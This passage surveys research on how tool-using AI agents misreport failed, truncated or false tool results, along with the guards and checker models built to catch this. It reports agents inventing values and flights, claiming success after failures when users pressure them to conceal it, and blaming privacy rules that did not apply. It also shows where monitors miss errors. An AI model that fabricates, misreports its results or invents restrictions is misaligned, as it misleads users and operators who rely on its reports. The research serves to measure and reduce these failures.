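| Change to the deployment prompt | Repaired | New | Remaining | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status line added | 92 | 1 | 6 | 0.87% |
| "Verify" replaces "rely on the tool's value" | 73 | 7 | 31 | 4.51% |
| "Verify" added beside "rely on the tool's value" | 67 | 15 | 45 | 6.54% |

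With the status line, 6 misreports remain (97 − 92 + 1), a rate of 0.87% (6/688). All three prompts tell the model to check. According to Sethi and colleagues, the status line works best because it also gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. Under the weaker instructions, a model that finds a blanked-out balance is still told to give a balance and has no approved way to say that it can't.

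This reading is plausible, but the status line, unlike the weaker instructions, also makes the model state a verdict before it writes the answer. Its list of failures also closely matches the benchmark's, so unless the weaker instructions contained the same list, part of the advantage may come from telling the model what to look for.

The line helped less with the frameworks' own prompts. On the eight systems the team held back while choosing the repair, CrewAI's misreport rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Across all the systems, LlamaIndex's rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56%, and smolagents' fell by about half, from 12.06% to 5.81%.

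Ordinary software can read the status line and hold back an answer marked FAILED. At least 99.69% of replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the replies without a status line contained fabrications. However, every lookup in the benchmark fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would score perfectly. Nobody has measured how often the status line makes an agent reject a good result. This is a real risk, because a "don't make it up" instruction made GPT-5 mini deny many facts that were in its text.

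### The judge and the word "dishonest"

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the agent, and LLM judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of its labels. The person and the judge agreed on 94.4% (17 of 18) of the items within the tools' scope, and the judge had found all ten fabrications in the sample. The check is too small to show whether the final rate is 0.87% or 2%, but it is enough for the main comparison, because a few wrong labels would not reverse a result of 92 repairs against one new misreport.

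"Dishonest" implies that the model knew it had no value and hid this. The experiment recorded only what the model wrote, and its results fit the simpler explanation that the model often fails to notice the problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing separately by injecting faults into 24 multi-step tasks and having a judge decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Six models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

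Kraishan found that asking two of the models to check each result made no difference, whereas both "verify" instructions helped in the bank-balance benchmark. This is probably because checking easily catches garbled output such as "#Zx!!" but is much less likely to catch a wrong number that otherwise looks normal.

### When agents misreport signalled failures

The zero rate for signalled failures was measured on plain questions from users who didn't pressure the model. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had openly failed, and labelled all 3,600 replies by hand. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that had not happened. The rate was 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

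The models made most of these false claims under pressure. When the user demanded a choice between fixed options, the three larger models falsely claimed success in 85% of replies. Requests to conceal the failure also led to many false claims. In neutral tasks the rate was close to zero, in line with Sethi and colleagues' result. The pressured tasks differed from the neutral ones in content as well as tone, so pressure may not explain the whole difference.

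A required format with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut false success to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a general instruction to be open about failures. Useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. This supports giving the model a set place to report failure, although every tool had failed in this test too.

Agents with more freedom also do worse when a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) let four agents work with real files and databases for up to 20 steps, and made one of their tools fail. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. The fabrication rate depends heavily on the model. In a separate test with an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs.

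Partial data was the worst case, with fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Half the rows still add up to a believable total, but cut-off results were almost harmless in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark because the cut removed the value itself, which made the gap obvious.

The usual remedies also work less well on such errors. Instructing agents never to fabricate lowered the fabrication rate from 15% to 6% when access was denied, but left it at about 40% when the data was partial. Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks an answer's values against the tool results. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% for partial data, because the wrong total matches the rows the agent received.

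A model may also answer from memory even when a tool reports that it found nothing. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to 557 general-knowledge questions from a Wikipedia search index and had the search tool reply that it had found nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 83.7% of the questions on average, up from 24.4% with ordinary search results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions, but they were wrong at least as often. A model could not get a bank balance or a flight number right this way.

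### Unsignalled failures in commercial services

Sethi and colleagues used artificial tools, so their rates do not show how often real tools fail silently. The *Errors* page in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, tells developers to signal a failure by setting a field called "isError" to true, so that the model can read the error and recover. This only works if the tool detects its own failure.

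Many commercial services report success even when they don't recognise a search term. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The code "vp" returned 28,417 people, but "vice_president" returned none, with the same success status, because the service didn't recognise it. An agent cannot tell this result from a search that really had no matches.

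The team sent altered calls to services from 27 vendors. When a machine-readable description listed the permitted values, all 111 calls produced an error. When the values appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed without producing an error. The team reached the vendors through Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and disclosed this as a competing interest.

They also had twelve models use the live services, and 94 runs ended with an empty result of this kind. In 41% of them the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Agents retried with another term in 11 runs, but none found the right term.

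The most effective fix was changing the tool's description. Models chose an invalid department name in 88 of 88 attempts when the description gave one example, and in 0 of 89 when it listed the permitted values in machine-readable form.

Incomplete results are also common in scientific tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 such tools and found that the most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

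### Invented policy reasons

An agent can also admit that it didn't get a value but give a false reason. Singh (2026) tested for this in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, using twelve artificial business tools that returned empty, null, malformed or incomplete data with a success status. Four older models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3, answered 30 routine requests. Nothing in the prompt or the tool descriptions restricted access to the data.

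The models blamed a restriction in only one of 396 valid replies (0.25%). Singh then added a standard instruction to protect privacy and not share confidential information, and the number rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). For instance, one agent was asked for a patient's allergy history and cited "privacy and security protocols" when the tool had returned nothing useful. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, and the rest involved contracts, staff records and user profiles. The models never blamed a restriction when asked for stock levels or account balances.

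These excuses can mislead the operator as well as the customer, because they make a broken database look like a privacy rule being applied. A person who relabelled all 16 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed 15. It is less certain that the reasons are invented, since the added instruction mentions confidential information and a medical record is an obvious example. Singh replies that no rule covered these particular records, and that the tool had failed anyway.

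Sethi and colleagues also found few such excuses. Their agent gave about 12 in 688 replies under the neutral prompt and one under the deployment prompt, so nearly all of its misreports were fabrications.

Singh also reports fabrication in 56.6% of replies under the plain prompt, but this figure counts any reply that treats the empty result as real information. One agent's statement that no profile data was available for a user counted as fabrication, while another's statement that it was unable to retrieve a profile and that the data might not be available counted as honest. The difference matters because only the first makes a claim about the database. But an empty list can be a correct result, so the 56.6% does not measure how often agents invent values.

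### Recovering from a failed call

In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark the best an agent can do is admit failure. In practice it can often try again or use another tool. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured this with ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks in which a chosen tool fails in one of four ways. The failure is either an explicit error or a valid-looking wrong result, such as a negative stock count, and it is either temporary or permanent. Recovery means retrying after a temporary failure, switching to another tool after a permanent one, or stopping if no other tool will do. With a prompt that warned of possible failures, nine models recovered at these average rates:

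| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Valid-looking wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The explicit error helps most when a retry would fix the problem. If the failure is permanent, the agent must also find another approach, and many do not, even when they detect the failure.

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks with a temporary explicit error, up from 49% without it and almost as many as with no failure. For temporary wrong results, the warning raised its success from 5.75% to 27.75%. Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points more success on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points more recovery.

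The placement of an error message also matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that after a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They then restated the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should work. This raised success on ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. The added message brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, which include silently corrupted values.

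Training can help too. *PALADIN* (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples of recovery and raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Advice in the prompt is less dependable. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) found that a first version changed success by −8 to +1 points. A revised version helped GPT-4o mini, but two newer models completed the recoverable cases without it.

Retrying is safe for lookups but not for every action. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove that an action failed. If a booking call times out after the airline has issued the ticket, a second call may buy another ticket.

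## Tool results that misstate the records or contradict the model's memory

A tool can also return a complete, readable value that misleads the agent. The value may answer a different question from the one the user asked, or the software that writes the tool result may have distorted the record. Sometimes the value is correct but conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the agent has to choose between them.

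### True results for the wrong question

The airline's agent makes its mistake in the tool call, where it repeats the outbound search for the return leg. It then offers XA 214 as the flight home. Comparing this answer with the tool result doesn't reveal the mistake, because the result includes that flight number.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested whether agents recover from such mistakes. They started from 200 logs of successful runs on ToolBench, a set of tasks that use real online services. They cut each log short and added one faulty call, together with the reply it produced. The call used the wrong tool, left out the arguments, misnamed an argument or gave an argument a wrong value. Nine models, now all dated, continued from that point, and GPT-4o judged whether they completed the task. Compared with continuing from a log without the fault,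 completion fell by this many percentage points:

| Model | Wrong tool | No arguments | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 5.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 7.5 | 13.0 | 23.3 |
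| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 20.3 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that completion usually fell by more than 12% after faulty arguments and by less than 8% after a wrong tool. Their figures only partly support this. Five of the six open models lost more than 12 points after a wrong value, but the three OpenAI models lost at most 5. Both Llama models lost more than 8 points after a wrong tool.

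Xiong and colleagues attribute this to agents blindly trusting the reply and carrying on. The results for the two Qwen models fit this explanation well. The larger model recovered almost completely from a call without arguments, but did hardly better than the smaller one after a call with a wrong value. They attribute the difference to reasoning, which they think improves less with model size than the ability to follow a format. The tool's reply may also matter, since a call without arguments tends to produce an error message, while a call with a wrong value usually produces a normal-looking result. The study measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents passed the irrelevant result on to the user.

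### What the formatter leaves out

Even when the tool call is correct, the model receives only a text version of the record. That text is produced by a formatter, the code that converts a tool's internal result into something a model can read. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied the formatters of a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search its archive of 17,807 documents.

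The assistant's date search fetched at most 20 documents, and its formatter counted only those. The result for 1920 therefore began with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive has 4,772 from that year. The agent cannot see the database or the code, so it has no way to know that the other 4,752 exist.

Jeffries found three more faults of this kind. A text search covered only the first million characters of each field, but when it found nothing, the formatter reported that the full text had been searched. In one document the search term began at character 1,000,072, just past the limit. Another formatter estimated page numbers from the position of a match and printed them as if they came from a record, but a reviewer caught this fault before release. In the third case, documents and page scans have separate numbering systems, and all but two of the document numbers are also valid scan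 numbers for unrelated items. The formatter did not label the numbers by type, and an agent in production cited a document number as a scan. This was a mix-up, because the reference looked valid but led to the wrong item.

To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote each tool result in two versions, one misleading and one clear. The clear version for 1920 stated that it showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 32 held-out cases five times under both wordings, for 960 answers in all. Two LLM judges compared the answers with a list of forbidden claims drawn up beforehand, and a person settled their disagreements. These shares of answers contained a forbidden claim:

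| Fault in the formatter | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Partial search described as full | 100% | 8% |
| Shortened list presented as complete | 62% | 0% |
| Estimate presented as a record | 100% | 20% |
| Identifier without a label | 100% | 94% |

The 62% is comparatively low because the judges accepted answers that gave 20 as the number the search found. Those answers are literally true, but a user could easily mistake 20 for the archive's total.

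Clear wording barely helped with identifiers. In these cases, the user asked for a scan number, but the tool result contained only a document number, which the clear version marked "doc". The right answer was that no scan number was available, but only 7 of 120 answers gave it. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number wherever a scan number belongs.

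The test was deliberately hard. Its cases came from known faults, and the agents could not make a second call, so the percentages do not estimate how often an assistant in ordinary use misleads users. The clear version also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, and these may account for some of the improvement.

Shortened tool results can be common. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) counted them in 720 evaluation runs of a deployed system that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. The system shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, or 34%. One field reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%. In a separate test, cutting whole rows instead of characters kept every field.

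Agents can often work around shortened output if the notice marking the cut includes advice on what to do. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 cases in which software had shortened the output shown to a coding agent. When the notice included advice to narrow the query, the agent did so in its next step in 76.9% of cases, compared with 44.0% when the notice only marked the cut. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 50 cases of the second type and the notices were not randomly assigned.

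### A checker that reads the same text

One common safeguard is to have a second model compare the agent's answer with the tool result. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case, for example that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920, and showed it to three models along with each version of the tool result. For the first three faults in the table, the models accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts under the misleading wording and rejected it in all 90 under the clear wording. In a sense they judged correctly under both wordings, because the false answer agreed with the misleading text.

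Jeffries then took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied what the checkers knew and what they had to judge. They accepted these shares:

| Question for the checker | Tool result only | Tool result and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Neither change was enough on its own. The data-faithfulness check that Cao and colleagues used on customer-service conversations has the same limit, because it treats whatever the tools returned as true.

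A tool can also mix up records itself. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table lists Store B with $450,000, but the altered tool result attaches that amount to Store A. The amount is plausible, so checking its size would miss the error, which can be found only by checking the original row. On 118 tasks with altered results, a GPT model running in three agent frameworks succeeded 59% to 67% of the time, down from 92% to 99% with unaltered results.

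Tao and Yin left the source tables intact, so the agents could always have looked again. When only the first result was wrong, repeating the task helped because the second attempt got correct data. When later results could be wrong too, some agents checked and still adopted the false answer. A useful check has to read the record through a route that doesn't have the same fault.

### Correct results that contradict the model's memory

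*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests the opposite situation, in which the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong. The benchmark has 1,000 standalone questions on finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the answer depends on a tool that returns a different value from the one a model has probably learned. For instance, a tool returns a share price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. Both numbers are believable, so an answer near $180 indicates the model did not use the result. The other 250 questions ask for general knowledge and need no tool.

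The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, it receives the prepared result and must then answer without further calls. A rule-based program and two LLM judges label the response by majority vote. Soni tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Used the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
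| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

In most failures, the model never made a valid call and so received no result. When they did receive a result, 17 of the 19 models nearly always used it, ignoring it on 0.7% to 5.5% of the questions. The two Llama models were the exceptions. The smaller one ignored the result in about 38% of the cases where it had called the tool, even though it called tools on 98% of the questions that needed none.

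"Ignored" also covers empty and vague answers, so not all of these cases involve a model replacing the tool's result with a remembered value. Soni does not claim to know where a wrong value came from. The low rates also depend on the prompt. Soni publishes the full finance prompt, which instructs the model to treat the tool's result as the truth and never substitute a remembered value. Models might ignore results more often without that instruction.

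### Wrong results that displace correct memory

A model that always repeated the tool's value would have done perfectly in Soni's test once it had called the tool, but it would do badly on an older benchmark, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024). The benchmark has 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, each with a document containing the answer. Wu, Wu and Zou altered the answer in the document by varying amounts and compared six models' answers with and without the document.

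When GPT-4o's remembered answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude 3 Opus gave the document's answer in 31.3% of these cases. When the document was right and the remembered answer was wrong, each model kept the remembered answer in only about 4% of cases.

The models were less likely to adopt an altered value the further it was from the truth and the more confident they had been in their own answer. For example, one document gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed this to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg, the same wrong answer it had given without the document.

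These models are from 2024, and their users supplied the documents directly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the same weakness in newer models that call tools themselves. They let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The models adopted the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases on average. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on a subset of the questions, this switching rate was between 33% and 40%.

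Yang and colleagues also altered the output of a program that does arithmetic. Six models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when it came from their own tool call, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Part of this gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups, and there was almost no gap with web searches. The arithmetic result still suggests that models sometimes accept a number because a tool produced it.

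The models often detected the conflict. In the arithmetic cases where two Qwen models gave the wrong number, their reasoning, which is fully visible, mentioned a problem 88% to 96% of the time and usually included the correct number. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong value included a warning to the user.

### Why "always trust the tool" repairs only one of the errors

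*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) defines memory bias as the probability that the model's final answer is wrong when the tool was right and the model's memory was wrong. Tool bias is the probability that the answer is wrong when the memory was right and the tool was wrong. Soni's benchmark measures something close to memory bias, while the tests with altered documents and search results measure tool bias.

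Suppose the two sources disagree and exactly one is right, and let *p* be the share of such conflicts in which it is the tool. The agent's overall error rate is then

error = *p* · M + (1 − *p*) · T

An agent that always follows the tool has M = 0 and T = 1, so its error rate is 1 − *p*. GPT-4o's figures from 2024 (M = 0.041, T = 0.608) suggest that this rule makes fewer errors than the model's own judgement once the tool is right in more than about 90% of conflicts. This estimate is rough and leaves out answers that matched neither source.

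The value of *p* varies with the subject and is not the same as the tool's general accuracy. A model has no useful memory of next week's fares or a customer's balance, so almost any disagreement there comes from an error in its memory. But if a search result contradicts something the model recalls reliably, the disagreement is evidence that the result is wrong. All 14 of Yang and colleagues' models recalled that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

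Wu and colleagues showed the trade-off by giving GPT-4 two prompts, a strict one that forbade it to use its own knowledge and a loose one that asked for reasonable judgement. GPT-4 followed the document less often with the loose prompt, especially when it was confident of its own answer. In another test, they used the model's own answer instead of the document-based one whenever the model was relatively more confident without the document. For GPT-4o, this cut tool bias by about two-thirds but quadrupled memory bias. The change was worthwhile on a benchmark full of false documents, but it probably wouldn't be for an airline whose timetable is nearly always right.

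Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge. The models adopted wrong answers less often (67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy when the search results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to resolve conflicts with further tool calls lowered adoption to 70.0% and left accuracy unchanged. This seems the better instruction, although the models still adopted most of the wrong answers. Cheng, Pan and Amiri tested known methods on older models, including prompts that warn of misinformation, and none resolved the conflicts effectively.

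For a company's own records, the sensible default is still to follow the tool. Soni's finance prompt usefully adds that if a value looks odd, the model must report it as received and may then say that it seems wrong.

### False listings planted for travel agents

Following the tool assumes that whoever supplied the data was trying to get it right. Hotel and flight listings on the open web offer no such guarantee. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM-Based Multi-Agent a Reliable Real-World Planner?*, collected real offers from booking sites and had a language model write attractive false ones in the same style. A planning agent then received four real and four false offers in random order and ranked them for the traveller. These are the shares of trials in which it put a real offer first:

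| Model | Hotels | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 50% |

GPT-4o did much worse with hotels than the 50% that random picking would give, because the false offers were better on things a planner looks for, such as price, rating and facilities. These offers were meant to be obviously suspicious to a person, for example by offering luxury at an implausible price.

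An agent can recommend one of these hotels without inventing, confusing or miscopying anything. Its answer can match the tool result word for word and pass every check that compares the two, so an agent that uses the data more faithfully is more likely to pass the false offer on to the traveller. Trying to meet the traveller's wishes can make things worse. An existing open-source planner based on Gemini 2.5 Pro put a real offer first in only about 13% of trials, for hotels and flights alike. Yao, Xu and colleagues think this is because its instructions emphasise keeping costs down.

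To fix this, they added a GPT-4o agent that labelled each offer as reliable or not before the planner saw it, and every model did better at this task. In two other tests, false reviewers or a false customer-service agent tried to talk the planner out of a genuine booking. There, the extra agent helped many of the weaker models but often worsened the results of stronger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yao, Xu and colleagues say this is probably because the false claims misled GPT-4o too.

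## A production travel assistant: copying flight data into the answer

Even when a listing is accurate and the tool returns it intact, the model can introduce errors, because most agents have it retype the listing to produce the answer. In the 2026 workshop paper *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured these errors in AwardWise, a commercial assistant that finds flights for cash or loyalty points. Hoang works for the company that runs AwardWise.

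### Two hundred trials with the right data

For 50 queries, Hoang saved the results from two real services, SerpAPI for ordinary fares and Seats.aero for seats that travellers can book with points. Because live fares change constantly, the saved results served as the ground truth. The model received the full flight list and a fixed instruction to present it, but not the customer's question, so it didn't have to search for or calculate anything.

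Each list went through four output conditions, making 200 trials. In three, the model wrote out the list as a Markdown table (plain text with marks between the columns), as a block of JSON (a format that programs can read), or under a "response_schema", a setting that forces the output into a prescribed structure. In the fourth, software sent the list to the user's screen without the model writing any of it.

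The score, field fidelity, is the share of fields in the list that match the saved data. The three model-written formats averaged 0.87 to 0.89, which Hoang describes as 11–13% of cells corrupted. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none triggered a warning. The forced structure did no better on average than the other two formats. It can require a departure time to be in a valid format, but a wrong time in that format, such as 08:15 instead of 18:15, still passes.

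For a list of ten flights with six fields each (flight number, airline, departure, arrival, stops and price), the rate means seven or eight wrong cells out of 60. If the errors fell at random, a given row would be fully correct with probability 0.88⁶, or about 46%, so roughly half the flights would have something wrong with them. Some changes matter much more than others:

| In the tool result | In the answer | Effect on the traveller |
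|---|---|---|
| Departs 18:15 | Departs 8:15 | Misleading: the traveller arrives ten hours early |
| XA 587 | XA 578 | Misleading: another flight, or none |
| €142 | €124 | Misleading: the wrong flight may look cheapest |
| Ten flights | Nine flights | Misleading: the missing one may be the best |
| Scandinavian Airlines | SAS | Cosmetic |
| 1 stop | One stop | Cosmetic |

Hoang gives no breakdown by type, so the share of misleading errors is unknown.

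The errors may also be much less evenly spread than this example assumes. A follow-up paper, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), describes a strict rule carried over from the first study, under which a list with the wrong number of rows scores zero, however accurate the rows are. An average of 0.88 could therefore also come from 44 travellers getting a perfect table and six getting one with flights missing.

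### The longest lists

The averages were similar, but the formats differed on the largest lists. One failure was a list that ended early without warning, and another was a connection that broke when it reached a limit on streamed output. Markdown probably caused the first and the JSON block the second, since Hoang names the failures in the same order as the formats. Only response_schema delivered these lists, and it took 1.5 times as long. A broken connection is probably less harmful than a shortened list, because the traveller may notice it.

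The follow-up varied the length directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 flights of a longer list and a request for afternoon departures only, so it had to select rows as well as copy them. A table counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every scored field matched. Each figure in the middle column comes from 18 runs over six routes. The last column is a simple calculation for comparison, which assumes a constant 3.6% risk of error for each flight received:

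| Flights received | Correct tables | Expected at constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% |
| 25 | 44% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 3% |

A constant risk of error per row is enough to explain this decline, as with the LOCA-bench scores. Hoang calls it a collapse as the table grows, which is how it would look to a user. The constant-risk calculation is rough because the real errors were clustered. In three runs with 100 flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok, the model listed 20, 30 and 34 afternoon departures, when there were 42.

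Hoang also read 99 failed answers from a related test on list size. In 96 of them, the rows were real and copied almost perfectly, but the answer contained the wrong set of rows. Altered flight numbers were rarer, appearing in 25 of 943 tables, most of them long. In one table, the connecting flight BR62 became BR68. These results are some evidence against interference between similar rows as the main cause, since interference would probably swap values more often than it drops flights.

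*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) likewise separates wrongly copied values from omissions. The distinction matters because a checker that only looks up each value in a table will not detect missing rows, so it must also count the rows.

### Sending the data around the model

Hoang's remedy uses Server-Sent Events, a web standard that lets a server push labelled messages to a browser over one open connection. In the fourth condition, the server sends the model's text under one label and the tool's data under another. The application builds the flight table from the data and shows the model's text beside it. Hoang reports 100% fidelity, with results arriving 3.8 times faster than in Markdown.

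The design guarantees the 100% because the model writes none of the cells and so cannot miscopy one. The figure measures only fidelity to the tool result. If the tool returned a shortened archive search or a false hotel offer, the assistant would display it unchanged.

The guarantee also does not cover the text beside the table. The table may correctly list XA 587 at €142 while the model's sentence gives the price as €124 or wrongly recommends another flight as cheaper. The model still decides what to search for and which flights to show.

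The follow-up measured some of those decisions. In the deployed assistant, the flight records stay in storage outside the model's context. When a customer writes "only morning departures", the model translates this into filter settings, an ordinary program applies them, and the matching rows go straight to the screen. Hoang compared this with a version in which the model kept the list in its context and rewrote the table after every request. Over 24 scripted conversations, each run three times, these shares of tables were fully correct:

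| Model | Direct delivery | Model rewrites the table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.0% | 17.4% |

Direct delivery failed 26 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 of those failures came from wrong filter settings. In those cases, the customer saw accurate details of real flights that didn't match the request. GPT-4o mini's 67% shows that a lot can still go wrong when the model only has to choose. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well copy long tables better.

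The two designs also behaved differently when a search never ran. In an early run, a customer asked for flights from London to Rome under 10,800 points. The model that rewrote tables offered BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Neither was in the saved data, which held 27 matching flights at 7,500 points. The model then filtered and sorted these made-up flights for the rest of the conversation. Under direct delivery, the same fault produced an empty table. Hoang traces part of the problem to examples in the prompt that led the model to invent flights, but even without those examples, it still did so in some conversations where no data had arrived.

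One weakness of the comparison is that the deployed filter program also produced the answer key, so a fault in it would count against only the rewritten tables. Another is that Hoang fixed several errors in the test and the product between versions. On the conversations common to both versions, direct delivery's lead with Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 34 to 50 points, and part of that increase remains unexplained.

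### An answer guard for when no tool has replied

An operator can also check the model's text with a fixed rule. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) does this for an agent that advises engineers who 3D-print steel parts with a laser. From the laser's power and speed, the agent's tools predict the size of the pool of molten metal, the volume of metal that spatters out, and the likely defects.

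The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When its tools worked, it copied the spatter value correctly in all 385 runs where it reported one from a tool. This is consistent with the flight results, because a typical answer here contained a handful of numbers, while a long flight table contains hundreds of cells.

The agent did invent one fact that the tools had left out. If a user asked for a power or speed outside the permitted range, the tool substituted the nearest permitted value and reported the change, but it didn't return the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent stated a false range, such as 160–240 watts instead of 160–430. After the developers added the range to the tool's output, the agent stated it correctly in all 50 answers.

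The guard instead applies when no tool has returned a usable result during the current turn. It blocks any answer that contains an imitation tool call written as text, or a spatter volume or melt-pool dimension in the units the tools use. The user gets a message that the values are unavailable. This rule runs in ordinary software, whereas the retrieval-status line depends on the model to declare a failed lookup.

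To test the guard, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani removed the tools but left the prompt that told the model to use them. The guard blocked 620 of the 755 resulting answers (82%), including all 612 that contained imitation tool calls. It let through 49 answers to requests for predictions. Most of these made false statements, such as a "spatter index" or an invented range, without the telltale units. The guard blocked none of 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

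Only eight of the blocked answers lacked an imitation tool call, so the rule about units accounted for few of the blocks. With a neutral prompt, the model stopped writing imitation calls but still gave unsupported predictions, verdicts or settings in 90% of the relevant runs, and the guard blocked just 12% of the answers. An expanded version also blocks predicted values and recommended settings unless the answer says that no model is available. It caught 62% of the unsupported answers that didn't say this. When the prompt told the model to say it, the unsupported answers that still left it out were mostly verdicts in words, and the expanded guard caught 11% of them. A rule against such verdicts would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

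A guard of this kind could stop the airline's agent from inventing flight XA 590 when no search had returned anything. It would not catch copying errors, because it no longer applies once a search has returned a result. If the search returns the row for XA 214 and the answer calls the flight XA 241, the answer passes.

### Evidence for the claim behind an action

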